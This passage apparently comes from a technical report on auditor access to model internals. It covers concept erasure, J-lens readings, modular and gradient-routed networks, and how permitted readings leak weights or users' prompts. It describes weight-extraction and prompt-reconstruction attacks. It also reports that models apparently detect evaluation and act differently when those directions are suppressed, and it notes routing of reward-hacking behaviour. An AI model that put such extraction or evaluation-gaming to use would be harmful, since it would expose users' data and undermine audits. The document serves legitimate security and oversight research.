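A holder who wants to hide one concept could instead remove it from the hidden state and release the rest. The best-understood method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). The holder collects hidden states labeled by, for example, whether the text mentions the user's health, and LEACE calculates the smallest change to the hidden states that stops every linear classifier from detecting the label.

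The method rests on an equivalence. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for both groups:

E[h | Z = 1] = E[h | Z = 0]

Here Z is the label. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output at that group's average hidden state. If both groups have the same average hidden state, the classifier gives both the same average output. With the convex losses normally used in training, varying the output around that average never lowers the expected loss, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

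To equalise the averages, LEACE first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. It then removes the directions that correlate with the label and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, this removes at most one direction out of thousands.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If texts without the concept always have the value 0 in some direction, and texts with it have −1 or +1 equally often, both groups average zero. LEACE then removes nothing, but squaring the value recovers the label perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents a similar two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The altered states also probably still determine the input text after losing one direction. If they do, anyone who recovers the text can see whether it mentions the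 user's health.

Even a linear reader can sometimes get around the guarantee. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied hospitals that share the internal representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospitals want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE was applied, a linear reader who looked only at patients with the same diagnosis could still detect the tube.

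This conflict is built into the problem. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of patients with and without the diagnosis, and suppose the tube makes no difference to the average within either group. The overall averages for patients with and without a tube then differ by

β(m₁ − m₀)

where β is how much more common the diagnosis is among patients with a tube. LEACE requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, m₁ and m₀ must be equal, and a linear reader can no longer detect the diagnosis that was the reason for sharing the data. The holder can hide the tube overall or hide it within each diagnosis, but it can't do both and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis.

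He and colleagues worked with image models. Their alternative method hides the attribute within each diagnosis, but guarantees this only for the data used to fit it. Leakage within groups also occurs with text. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, most methods that passed the overall linear test still leaked heavily within each task group.

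Nonlinear erasure removes more than linear erasure, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), only linear erasure has come with a proof. The paper offers a nonlinear autoencoder with a guarantee that holds under stated conditions on the whole population of data. Stronger removal can also remove other information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. All these methods also need someone to name the concept in advance, so none can hide a secret the holder hasn't thought of.

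### Words as names

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a different way to name what is in a hidden state, which gives each token in a model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. A holder would not need to train a dictionary or guess at labels, because each direction already has a word attached.

Their tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given layer, they measure how a small change to the hidden state would change the final layer's hidden state, at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand varied prompts to get a matrix J, and calculate

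lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the same formula without J. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model could put into words in many contexts, beyond the word it is about to produce in this one.

For example, the prompt "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" never names the spider, so the model has to identify it. When the researchers swapped the "spider" and "ant" directions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* describes a similar prompt on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, where "spider" topped the J-lens list in three middle layers, although that was a single example.

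These directions affect the model's answers much more than their share of the variance suggests. Gurnee and colleagues split a concept's representation into a part that a few J-lens directions could account for and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

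For some purposes, this comes close to the second kind of address. A holder could let an auditor read the score for "fake" while a model takes a safety test. Gurnee and colleagues found that such words appeared when a model had apparently detected that it was being evaluated, and that suppressing the directions for those words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model did not otherwise show.

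But the J-lens doesn't divide the hidden state into compartments. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap, and many combinations of tokens can describe the same hidden state. To choose one, the researchers look for a combination of at most about 25 directions, none with a negative strength. The J-space is the set of all states that such combinations can form. *J-Space* describes it as "neither a vector space nor a hidden room". At any layer, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and in roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens's readings are mostly noise.

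The model can also represent the same fact in a second form outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. A holder who blocked every reading of the "Spanish" direction would not affect the other representation, and a simple probe might find it.

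Blocking changes at one layer is unreliable for a similar reason. The remainder of a concept's representation had a small effect on the model's answers, but holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer eliminated it. Later layers were apparently rebuilding the concept from the remainder. A rule against writing "rugby" at layer 20 would therefore have to cover every way the model could arrive at "rugby" in later layers.

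The names are also less precise controls than the best examples suggest. Exchanging "France" for "China" was meant to change the answers to questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across all the concepts tested this way, the exchange gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Concepts that need several tokens are hard to name at all. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that watching the J-space is enough to monitor a model, partly because a harmful behaviour might become so automatic that it no longer passes through the J-space.

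### What survives of the debugger's tools

A **breakpoint** carries over best, because a hook can pause the model at a definite point in the computation, such as before layer 20 at token 7. On a private copy of the model, the state then stays unchanged for as long as the auditor likes. On a shared server, pausing would hold up everyone else in the batch. Rows in the batch also move between steps, and some values the auditor might want, such as attention scores, never reach main memory. Even on a private copy, she can't set a breakpoint at the moment when the model decides to deceive someone, because no line of the program corresponds to that decision.

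A **watchpoint** on a chip catches every use of an address. A neural network uses every layer's hidden state for every token, so a watchpoint on layer 20 would go off constantly. A condition on content is still useful, such as an alarm when a probe's score passes a threshold, and ORIGAMI and LMSM can both run conditions like this. But a probe misses some cases and raises false alarms on others, so a contract that relies on a probe should state its measured error rates.

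A **protected region** mostly doesn't work within a single hidden state. Ordinary training doesn't separate activations the way TrustZone separates a chip's memory, though some researchers build networks that keep certain content in separate parts. Permissions can still follow the boundaries engineers have set between different users' requests, between weights and activations, and between earlier and later tokens. A holder can enforce those boundaries without knowing what any feature means.

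**Least privilege**, the principle of giving people only the access their task requires, can still apply if permissions are defined by something other than address. He et al. apply it to the conclusions a recipient could draw from shared data. For an audit, this means approving a computation and its output, as a chip company would when signing a program for an introspection unit. Permission to see "the average score of this probe on these 3,000 transcripts" is far narrower than permission to read "layer 20", even though the probe reads all of layer 20 to compute the score.

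The holder can also limit how much information leaves. A full hidden state can carry tens of thousands of bits per token, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. After 100 such answers, the auditor has received at most 100 bits, regardless of her skill or how features overlap. No current method can similarly guarantee what those bits are about. A single bit can show whether a particular customer is ill, so someone still has to examine each program and judge what its answers could reveal.

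## Networks built with separable or addressable parts

Ordinary training doesn't confine any subject to its own part of a network, but a model developer could try to train a network so that knowledge of virology, for example, ends up in a part chosen beforehand. Access permissions could then specify that part.

For this to work, the part needs three properties, and it can have one without the others. Location means someone can point to the part, as an engineer can to an address. Removability means the holder can delete the part or switch it off and still have a working model. Completeness means the part holds all the content in question, so closing it off leaves no other source. For example, secure memory is incomplete if a programmer has left a copy of the payment key in ordinary memory.

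A holder who wants to withhold something needs the separable part to contain all of it, while a holder who wants to let an auditor read about a single subject is concerned with whether the part contains anything else.

### Choosing where a network learns

Ordinary training uses the gradients from the backward pass to change every weight a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this step so that chosen texts mainly change a chosen region of the network:

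1. The developer labels some of the training data and assigns each label to a region.
2. The model processes every text in the normal way, using all its regions.
3. In the backward pass, a mask multiplies the gradients. For a text labelled "virology", it lets them through to the virology region and blocks them in the places the developer has chosen to protect.
4. The weights that still receive gradients change, so the virology region does most of the learning from that text.
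5. After training, the developer can delete the region and briefly train the rest to repair the damage.

The masking takes one line of code, which replaces an activation a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here m is the mask, and stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals a, so the mask leaves the model's output unchanged but multiplies the gradient by m.

In the experiment closest to a read permission, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and 5–9 to the other, then trained a separate decoder on the 5–9 half alone. This decoder could rebuild the high digits but produced almost the same image for every low one. Someone allowed to read only that half would learn little about which low digit an image showed, although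 she might be able to tell that it was low.

Researchers routed the token "California" to the first entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18 of a language model with 303 million parameters. That entry aligned more closely with "California" than with any other token, and adding a single number to it made the model write about California. Restricting who can change this entry would therefore restrict who can steer the model toward California this way, whereas a single entry in an ordinary model has no such clear role. The experiment doesn't rule out that other entries also hold information about California.

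"Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also lined up with the entry, though nobody had routed them there. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region has a useful feature, that feature also helps predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from. Absorption helps developers who can't label everything, but it also means the region can take on more than they assigned to it.

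Their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave less clear results. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology examples, the increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text. They knew which neurons to delete, but the model needed repair afterward, and most of the initial increase in error on biology text didn't last.

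### Better separation, and what leaks

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter with selective gradient masking. Labelled text can update only the weights in its region. Training switches off the region on text confidently judged harmless, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and assigned biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They then deleted this region and calculated how much ordinary training would give the same prediction error. On biology, the model did as well as an ordinary model with about 1% of the training compute. The equivalent loss of compute was 5% on general subjects and 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some damage to these neighbouring subjects is unavoidable,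 since even leaving the biology articles out of training caused a 7% loss there.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to one region of the network. They left 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the region, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are all still very small.

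Retraining is a harsher test of how completely the knowledge was removed. With its biology region removed, the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's hidden states on unwanted text, needed only 13 million. A model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects also needed 92 million, so by this test removing the region was about as thorough as filtering the training data.

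A holder who wants to offer biology to some customers also needs the full model to be good at it. With the strictest masking, the full model lost the equivalent of 85% of its training compute on biology. Looser masking cut this loss to 30%, and deleting the biology region still raised it to 88%.

### Modules with a switch

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a network for this use. Each layer has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. Its output is

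h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or a module, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. During training, a virology text runs through the core and the virology module and always updates the module. It updates the core only some of the time, according to a probability that the developer sets.

Roland and colleagues' main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be turned on or off, which gives 16 combinations. A public chatbot might get none of the modules and a vaccine laboratory only virology. The researchers compared their model with five separately trained ones, each of which had seen the general data and at most one of the subjects. The modular model performed about as well as the five, with a fifth of the training compute. Turning on all the modules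 didn't worsen its performance on virology. In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between restricted and unrestricted models widened with size.

The modules don't hold everything the model learns about their subjects. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core also learned from about half of the specialist batches. Even a core that had never seen a subject would learn something about it from related text. In an experiment with children's stories, switching off the module for one topic left the model as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic reached 65%. Modules do best when data is mislabelled. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the average on switched-off subjects was 60%, against 85% for filtering.

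The switches resemble Arm's debug signals, although Roland and colleagues compare them with access control in general. A serving engine could keep a row of switches for every request, much as ORIGAMI does for its programs, and set them according to a signed certificate. Roland and colleagues tested the switches, including combinations of them, but did not test a service that authenticates customers. They don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation.

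### Moving content in a finished model

These methods start before training, so they can't help a holder who already has a trained model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge of hazardous biology after training, in mixture-of-experts models with at least 26 billion parameters. The layers of these models contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, such as 8 out of 256.

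REX adds eight experts to each layer. The new experts start as copies of existing experts used much more for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the corresponding experts. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

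The results for Qwen3.5, one of three models tested, show why removal and completeness need separate tests. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Clean-up only, no new experts | 41.6% | 81.8% |
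| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Same, with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Putting the experts back restores nearly all of the hazardous ability, so they hold enough to supply it. But removing them without the clean-up leaves the model with more than half of its original margin over guessing, so the content was also in the rest of the network.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that the removal survives further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, the WMDP-Bio score rose only to 42.8%, while the RMU comparison model reached 78.3%. In that experiment, however, the developer trained the model with the new experts in place and removed them at the end, which people who download the public version can't do because they don't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues trained the stripped model directly, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%,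 even though they had excluded life-science texts from the training data. REX therefore looks better suited to a model that stays on the holder's servers than to one whose weights are public.

Other work applies routing to behaviour and to memorised text. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) confined cheating on training tasks to removable neurons in models of up to 32 billion parameters, though they consider their evidence for absorption weak. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) routes passages that recur in the training data to designated neurons. The separation worsens if repeats of the same passage often carry different labels.

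These designs separate what the weights contribute, but not necessarily what an auditor would read. A virology module takes in the whole hidden state, which every other part also uses, and adds its output back to it, so the module's activations could carry traces of the user's name or mood. Permission to switch the module on or off is therefore sound, but permission to read only its activations may reveal more than virology. The digit experiment tested something like this read permission, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a large language model.

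Cloud and colleagues suggest a third use, in which overseers monitor a known module to detect when the model uses a particular capability. REX offers some indirect support, because the new experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and at most about 20% on general text. Those figures are averages, and evaluating an alarm would also require error rates for individual conversations.

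### Fewer connections and named neurons

A developer can also make the whole network easier to separate into parts without deciding in advance what each part will do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so it's easier to trace what it affects.

For a given task, the researchers remove parts of the model until only a minimal circuit of the neurons and connections the task needs remains. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely. The circuit was both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is unusually good evidence of completeness, but the evidence covers only simple behaviours.

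Sparse circuits may still share parts, so removing one could damage another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. It also describes sparse models as keeping only some of their ability to model language. The comparison of circuit sizes doesn't show this loss because it uses models matched by prediction error.

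In principle, a holder could let an auditor read or change one circuit and nothing else. The OpenAI researchers also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate hidden states between the two. An auditor could request an activation by its place in the sparse model and receive a translation from the ordinary one. Any error in the bridge would make the access granted differ from the access intended. This use, too, appears to be untested.

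Concept-bottleneck models contain a layer in which each neuron learns a specific, understandable concept named in advance (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024). The paper extends the approach to text generation and to classification with more than 500,000 examples, without using another language model to label the concepts.

A certificate could then list concepts by name and specify whether the auditor may read or set each one, which is the closest match to a chip's registers. In a classifier whose answer depends only on that layer, everything that affects the answer must pass through a named neuron. Text generation is harder, because no list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word, and any path around the layer would carry unnamed content. A neuron's activation can also take many values, so a neuron named "complaint" could carry information about who is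 complaining. Before relying on such a certificate, the holder would need to measure what other information each neuron carries.

### Memories that have addresses

Some networks contain a large table that the model consults as it runs. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), each row has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) increases the number of rows to several million. For each token, the layer computes a query q, finds the few rows I whose keys match it best, and mixes their values:

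s = softmax(K_I q), y = s V_I

Every row has a number, so the holder could log which rows a request used or block some of them. But training determines what each row contains, so the row numbers are as uninformative as the entries of a hidden state.

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calculates the address from the text itself. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) gives the example of "Diana, Princess of Wales", a name that an ordinary model pieces together over several layers. Engram looks up short sequences of tokens instead:

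1. It gives tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation the same number.
2. It takes the last two, three or four tokens and puts their numbers through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns them into row numbers.
3. It fetches those rows and joins them into one vector.
4. It compares the vector with the current hidden state and calculates a gate, which reduces the contribution if the two don't fit.

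Networks with addressable parts are already in use on a large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules. Each module has eight tables for each of three sequence lengths, making 48 tables in total, with about 16 million rows each. The row addresses depend only on the text, so the server can fetch rows from its main memory before the model needs them.

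An operator could therefore work out which rows a phrase will use and block them with ordinary memory protection. This is the only design here where a chip-style rule about addresses could apply literally. But phrases share rows, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Suppose one table has 7 rows, another has 11, and the hash is the remainder after dividing by the table's size. Phrases number 30 and 37 both use row 2 of the first table, but rows 8 and 4 of the second. Blocking the rows for phrase 30 would also remove part of phrase 37. With eight tables, two phrases rarely share every row, so blocking one rarely removes all of another, though it can still remove part.

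Completeness is the larger problem. "The mother of Prince William" leads to different rows from "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the rest of the network may have learned the same facts. Even when the model fetches a row, the gate may mostly suppress it, so a watchpoint on the row shows only that the phrase occurred. A text search would have shown that with less computation. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) adds that a version of Engram in one of the Qwen models mixes each token's result with those from three, six and nine tokens earlier, so anyone who read the memory's output after that step would see several lookups combined. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) treats Engram as a way to save computation and expensive GPU memory. Engram's use for access control seems to be untested.

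### The stored keys and values

The key-value cache of an ordinary transformer is also an addressable memory, but it holds activations, while a memory layer holds trained weights. Each cached value has an exact position, such as layer 20, head 3, token 4, and the serving engine can delete it.

Suppose a user writes "I have diabetes. What should I eat?" and the holder wants an auditor to read the cache without learning about the illness. Deleting the entries for "diabetes" isn't enough, because attention carries information from that token into the hidden state that the model uses to compute later layers' entries for "eat". The first layer's entries depend only on their own token and its position. The cache has location and removability, but from the second layer onwards it lacks completeness.

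The holder can still remove the word properly by discarding every cache entry from "diabetes" onwards and rerunning the rest of the message without it. This works because earlier entries never depend on later tokens, but it takes extra computation and produces the cache of a different conversation.

For the same reason, if a company's instructions come before the user's message, an auditor can read all the cached entries for those instructions without learning anything the user wrote. Serving engines already rely on this separation when they reuse the cached start of one request for another.

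## What a permitted reading can give away

An auditor who stays within her permission can still learn more than the holder meant to reveal. She, or anyone who steals her files, may be able to use the internal states to work out some of the model's weights, details of its design, or the text of a customer's conversation.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort the threats to a remote audit of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model into outside attackers, insiders, weak infrastructure, and inference from the audit's outputs or logs. They score each example from 1 to 5 for the resources it takes and, separately, for how far it depends on someone's intent. Accidentally posting an access key online scores 1 on both scales, while a government breaking in to steal the weights scores 5 on both. An auditor could reconstruct parts of the model without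 any breach, by systematically querying the interface the audit already provides. This scores 1 for resources and 3 for intent.

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer audits on the company's premises, but they think these are hard to arrange across borders without an international authority. For remote audits they propose several layers of protection: secure enclaves, interfaces that accept only certain queries, statistical noise, bandwidth limits, role-based permissions, and confidentiality agreements with penalties. Role-based permissions keep out unauthorised people and bandwidth limits slow theft, but only the query restrictions and the noise reduce what an authorised reader can infer.

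Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, but auditors would still have anything they had saved.

### How few readings fix a linear step

Several steps in a transformer are linear, which means that they multiply a vector by a fixed matrix of weights:

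y = Wx

Suppose x has two entries and we want to find one row of W. If the input (1, 0) gives 3, the row's first weight is 3. If the input (1, 1) gives 5, the second weight is 2. These two readings determine the row, so we can predict its output for any other input.

Each pair of an input x and its output y = Wx gives one equation for every row of W. Each row has d unknown weights, so d pairs determine the whole matrix, provided that the inputs are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If the columns of X are the inputs and the columns of Y are the corresponding outputs, then W = YX⁻¹.

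Llama 3 70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers. If a permission exposed both the input and the output of a linear step, each token would supply one pair, and three documents of 3,000 tokens each could be enough to work out the step's weights. A permission can expose both by accident, as level 2 on the numbered scale that Goyal and colleagues use shows. It gives an auditor the last hidden layer and the logits, which are the input and output of the unembedding matrix, apart from a normalisation step. In Llama 3 70B that matrix has more than a billion weights. Before deciding how many readings to allow, a holder should check whether any combination of them exposes both the input and the output of the same matrix.

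Hiding the inputs helps a great deal, because a reader who sees only y can't recover W and x separately. Multiplying W by an invertible matrix and x by its inverse gives the same output. The outputs still reveal something because the final normalisation fixes the length of the vector entering the unembedding matrix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that the logits must therefore lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which takes roughly d²/2 outputs to determine.

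| What the reader sees, at width 8,192 | Readings needed | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 8,192 | The whole matrix |
| Outputs only | About 8,192 | The matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its inputs |
| Outputs only, using the ellipse | About 33.6 million | The matrix, up to a rotation of its inputs |

Finlayson and colleagues estimate a hypothetical price of over $16 million for the 33.6 million outputs. Fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years with current methods, by a rough extrapolation. An auditor who can also read the final hidden states does not need to spend that money or time.

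Nonlinearity is a less certain protection. A whole layer contains attention's softmax and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network, so someone who reads the hidden states before and after layer 20 can't find its weights just by collecting as many equations as there are unknowns. But smaller models have been copied. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes 2016 work that copied linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries. In 2019, researchers with access to gradients could copy a two-layer network almost bit for bit.

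*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why such attacks don't scale to large language models. One is that outsiders can only send tokens, so they can't change an input slightly and measure how the output changes. Write access would remove that obstacle, because the auditor could set a layer's input directly. The failure of attacks on public interfaces is therefore weak evidence about what someone with internal access could do. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is a theoretical study of how to recover attention weights from queries, but it uses a simplified setting that, according to the paper, has no immediate implications.

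Noise increases the number of readings needed to extract the weights but does not rule extraction out. If the errors in different readings are independent, taking four times as many readings roughly halves the error in the estimated weights.

### What researchers have taken from models

In the best-known extraction from a commercial language model, Carlini and colleagues reported in March 2024 that they had recovered the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They used only what ordinary customers then had, the log probabilities of the top few tokens and logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. The matrices' inputs were hidden, so they recovered the matrices only up to an unknown mixing, as in the table's second row. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000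 in one version and $8,000 in another, but did not extract it. When they tested the method on an open 65-billion-parameter model, their measurement was within two of its true width of 8,192. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. By October 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that services that do return probabilities typically limit each reading to 20 tokens.

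Such restrictions also limit auditors, because two possible checks don't work if the provider returns only text. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports the same weakness in the final layer, and notes that customers could use it to detect when a provider has changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the parameters of a model's ellipse and use them to check whether a disputed output came from that model.

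Withholding scores also does not protect a model's skills. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do maths, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then had copies of the original model learn from the trained one through different kinds of access. The copies gained 12% of the improvement from the highest-scoring tokens and their scores, 56% from the scores of all tokens, and 96% from worked answers written by the trained model. A company that already sells its model's answers therefore has little reason to refuse an auditor scores for fear that she might copy the model's abilities. Nie and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and did not test hidden states.

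Hidden states reveal some trade secrets immediately. An auditor who receives a hidden state can count its entries to learn the model's width, which Carlini and colleagues had to pay to discover. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) used hidden states to identify, with almost no errors, which of three open model families an unknown model came from. A company that has built its product on a competitor's open model might want to keep that secret, although an auditor could have a good reason to ask.

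### Recovering what users wrote

Hidden states almost always determine the prompt, so the practical question is what someone with access to them needs to recover it. Dong and colleagues consider a dishonest auditor who is permitted to read internal states, saves them, and later reconstructs the users' prompts.

Researchers with a copy of the weights recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring 87 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong tokens. They also tested a method that doesn't require the weights. An auditor sends her own texts to the model, receives their hidden states, and trains a small translation model to turn the states back into text. On Llama 3.3 70B, this method scored 91 on prompts about mental health but only 60 on coding prompts, which were less like the translation model's training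 texts. An auditor with mediated access could use this second method, and she could do the translating after her access had ended.

The newest result, from July 2026, concerns a much smaller model, GPT-2. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports that a reader with the weights can exactly recover 97.5% of 10-token prompts from the model's last layer. The failures were mostly on common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly, so an error is more likely to affect a word like "the" than a diagnosis. The reader can also detect a wrong reconstruction by running it through the model and comparing the result with the saved states. The earlier method, SipIt, was faster and made no errors on the same kind of prompt, so the paper's main advance is showing where recovery fails.

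Both methods use the states of every token, but *Rep2Text* (2025) describes a way to decode information about the input from the last token's vector alone.

It's also hard to permit interpretability while forbidding the reconstruction of prompts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) modified a tool that trains a model to answer questions about activations. With the original prompt as the training target, the model learned to reconstruct prompts. Activation oracles, which helped the agent in AuditBench, belong to the same family of tools. A holder who approves one of these tools for use on customers' hidden states is also allowing most of what an attack would need.

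Output scores seem safer, though researchers disagree about how much safer. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, say that no existing method reliably recovers a prompt from the output text or logits alone. Finlayson and colleagues, citing other work, say that trained models can reliably reconstruct text from the full log probabilities it produced. A holder should probably not rely on the more reassuring view. Skapars and colleagues recovered 139 tokens of personal information from invented chatbot conversations, using the model's weights and part of its output. The same search method found six backdoor triggers in a poisoned model, so an auditor may have a legitimate use for it.

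### What each protection costs an audit

The surest way to protect users is for the auditor to write all the prompts herself. But then she cannot see how the deployed system treats real customers, including failures that no tester would think to provoke. To find those failures, the holder could ask some customers for permission to use their conversations. Test prompts don't protect the weights, and may make them easier to extract, because the auditor can choose prompts that give her independent inputs.

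The holder can also return scores instead of vectors, which suits an audit that checks a known claim. An auditor with a finished lie detector sends it to the holder, who runs it on 3,000 transcripts and returns 3,000 numbers instead of millions of activations. Activation patching can work this way too, because the auditor mainly wants to know how much the patch changed an output logit, such as the one for "Paris". But she can't use scores to train a new probe or sparse autoencoder, or to explore the activations for something unexpected, so this restriction would severely limit an open search for hidden objectives.

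An auditor can regain much of what she loses by running her code beside the model. The code can train a probe, search with gradients or fit an autoencoder on the holder's machines, and return only the results. The holder's staff then have to review every program, which slows the auditor down and shows the holder her tests in advance. They also have to check the output, because a program could hide part of a hidden state in the later decimals of an average. Rounding a score between 0 and 1 to two decimals leaves 101 possible values, or less than seven bits of information. No such simple limit is available for a trained autoencoder, which has millions of weights.

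Query caps based on the counting bound are a poor fit for audits. In the lie-detection experiments, 100 transcripts were enough to train a useful probe on one hidden layer. If each transcript had 100 tokens and the auditor received a vector for every token, she would have 10,000 readings. That is more than 8,192, so a cap strict enough to prevent extraction would also stop her audit. It makes more sense to keep one side of each matrix hidden, so that the cap only has to deal with slower attacks.

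Carlini and colleagues also found practical problems with caps. They considered capping logit-bias queries per prompt at a fifth of some assumed model width. The cap can't depend on the model's true width, because anyone who discovered the cap could then work out the width. The provider would also have to pool all customers' queries in case an attacker used several accounts, and that pool would itself be a privacy risk.

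An alternative to a fixed cap is to monitor queries for suspicious patterns. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, since each query may look plausible on its own while a window of many queries reveals the attacker. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier detectors have often proved easy to evade. An honest audit also consists of many varied queries, so it might trigger the detector too.

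Adding noise to hidden states has a poor record. Dong and colleagues tried several defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 against a reader without the weights:

- Compressing the model's weights to 4 or 8 bits barely affected the reconstructed text.
- Deleting 70% or more of the hidden state's entries at random reduced the model almost to guessing on a general knowledge test, yet the reconstructions still resembled the originals.
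- Noise in the input embeddings brought the test score below 40% before it did much to the reconstructions.

In these tests, the rest of the model had to work with the damaged states. A holder could instead add noise only to the auditor's copy. This wouldn't affect the model's answers, so the holder could use more noise. But Bell's tests on single hidden states, described earlier, suggest that noise strong enough to hide the text would also ruin most of what the auditor wants to measure.

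### Harmless answers that add up

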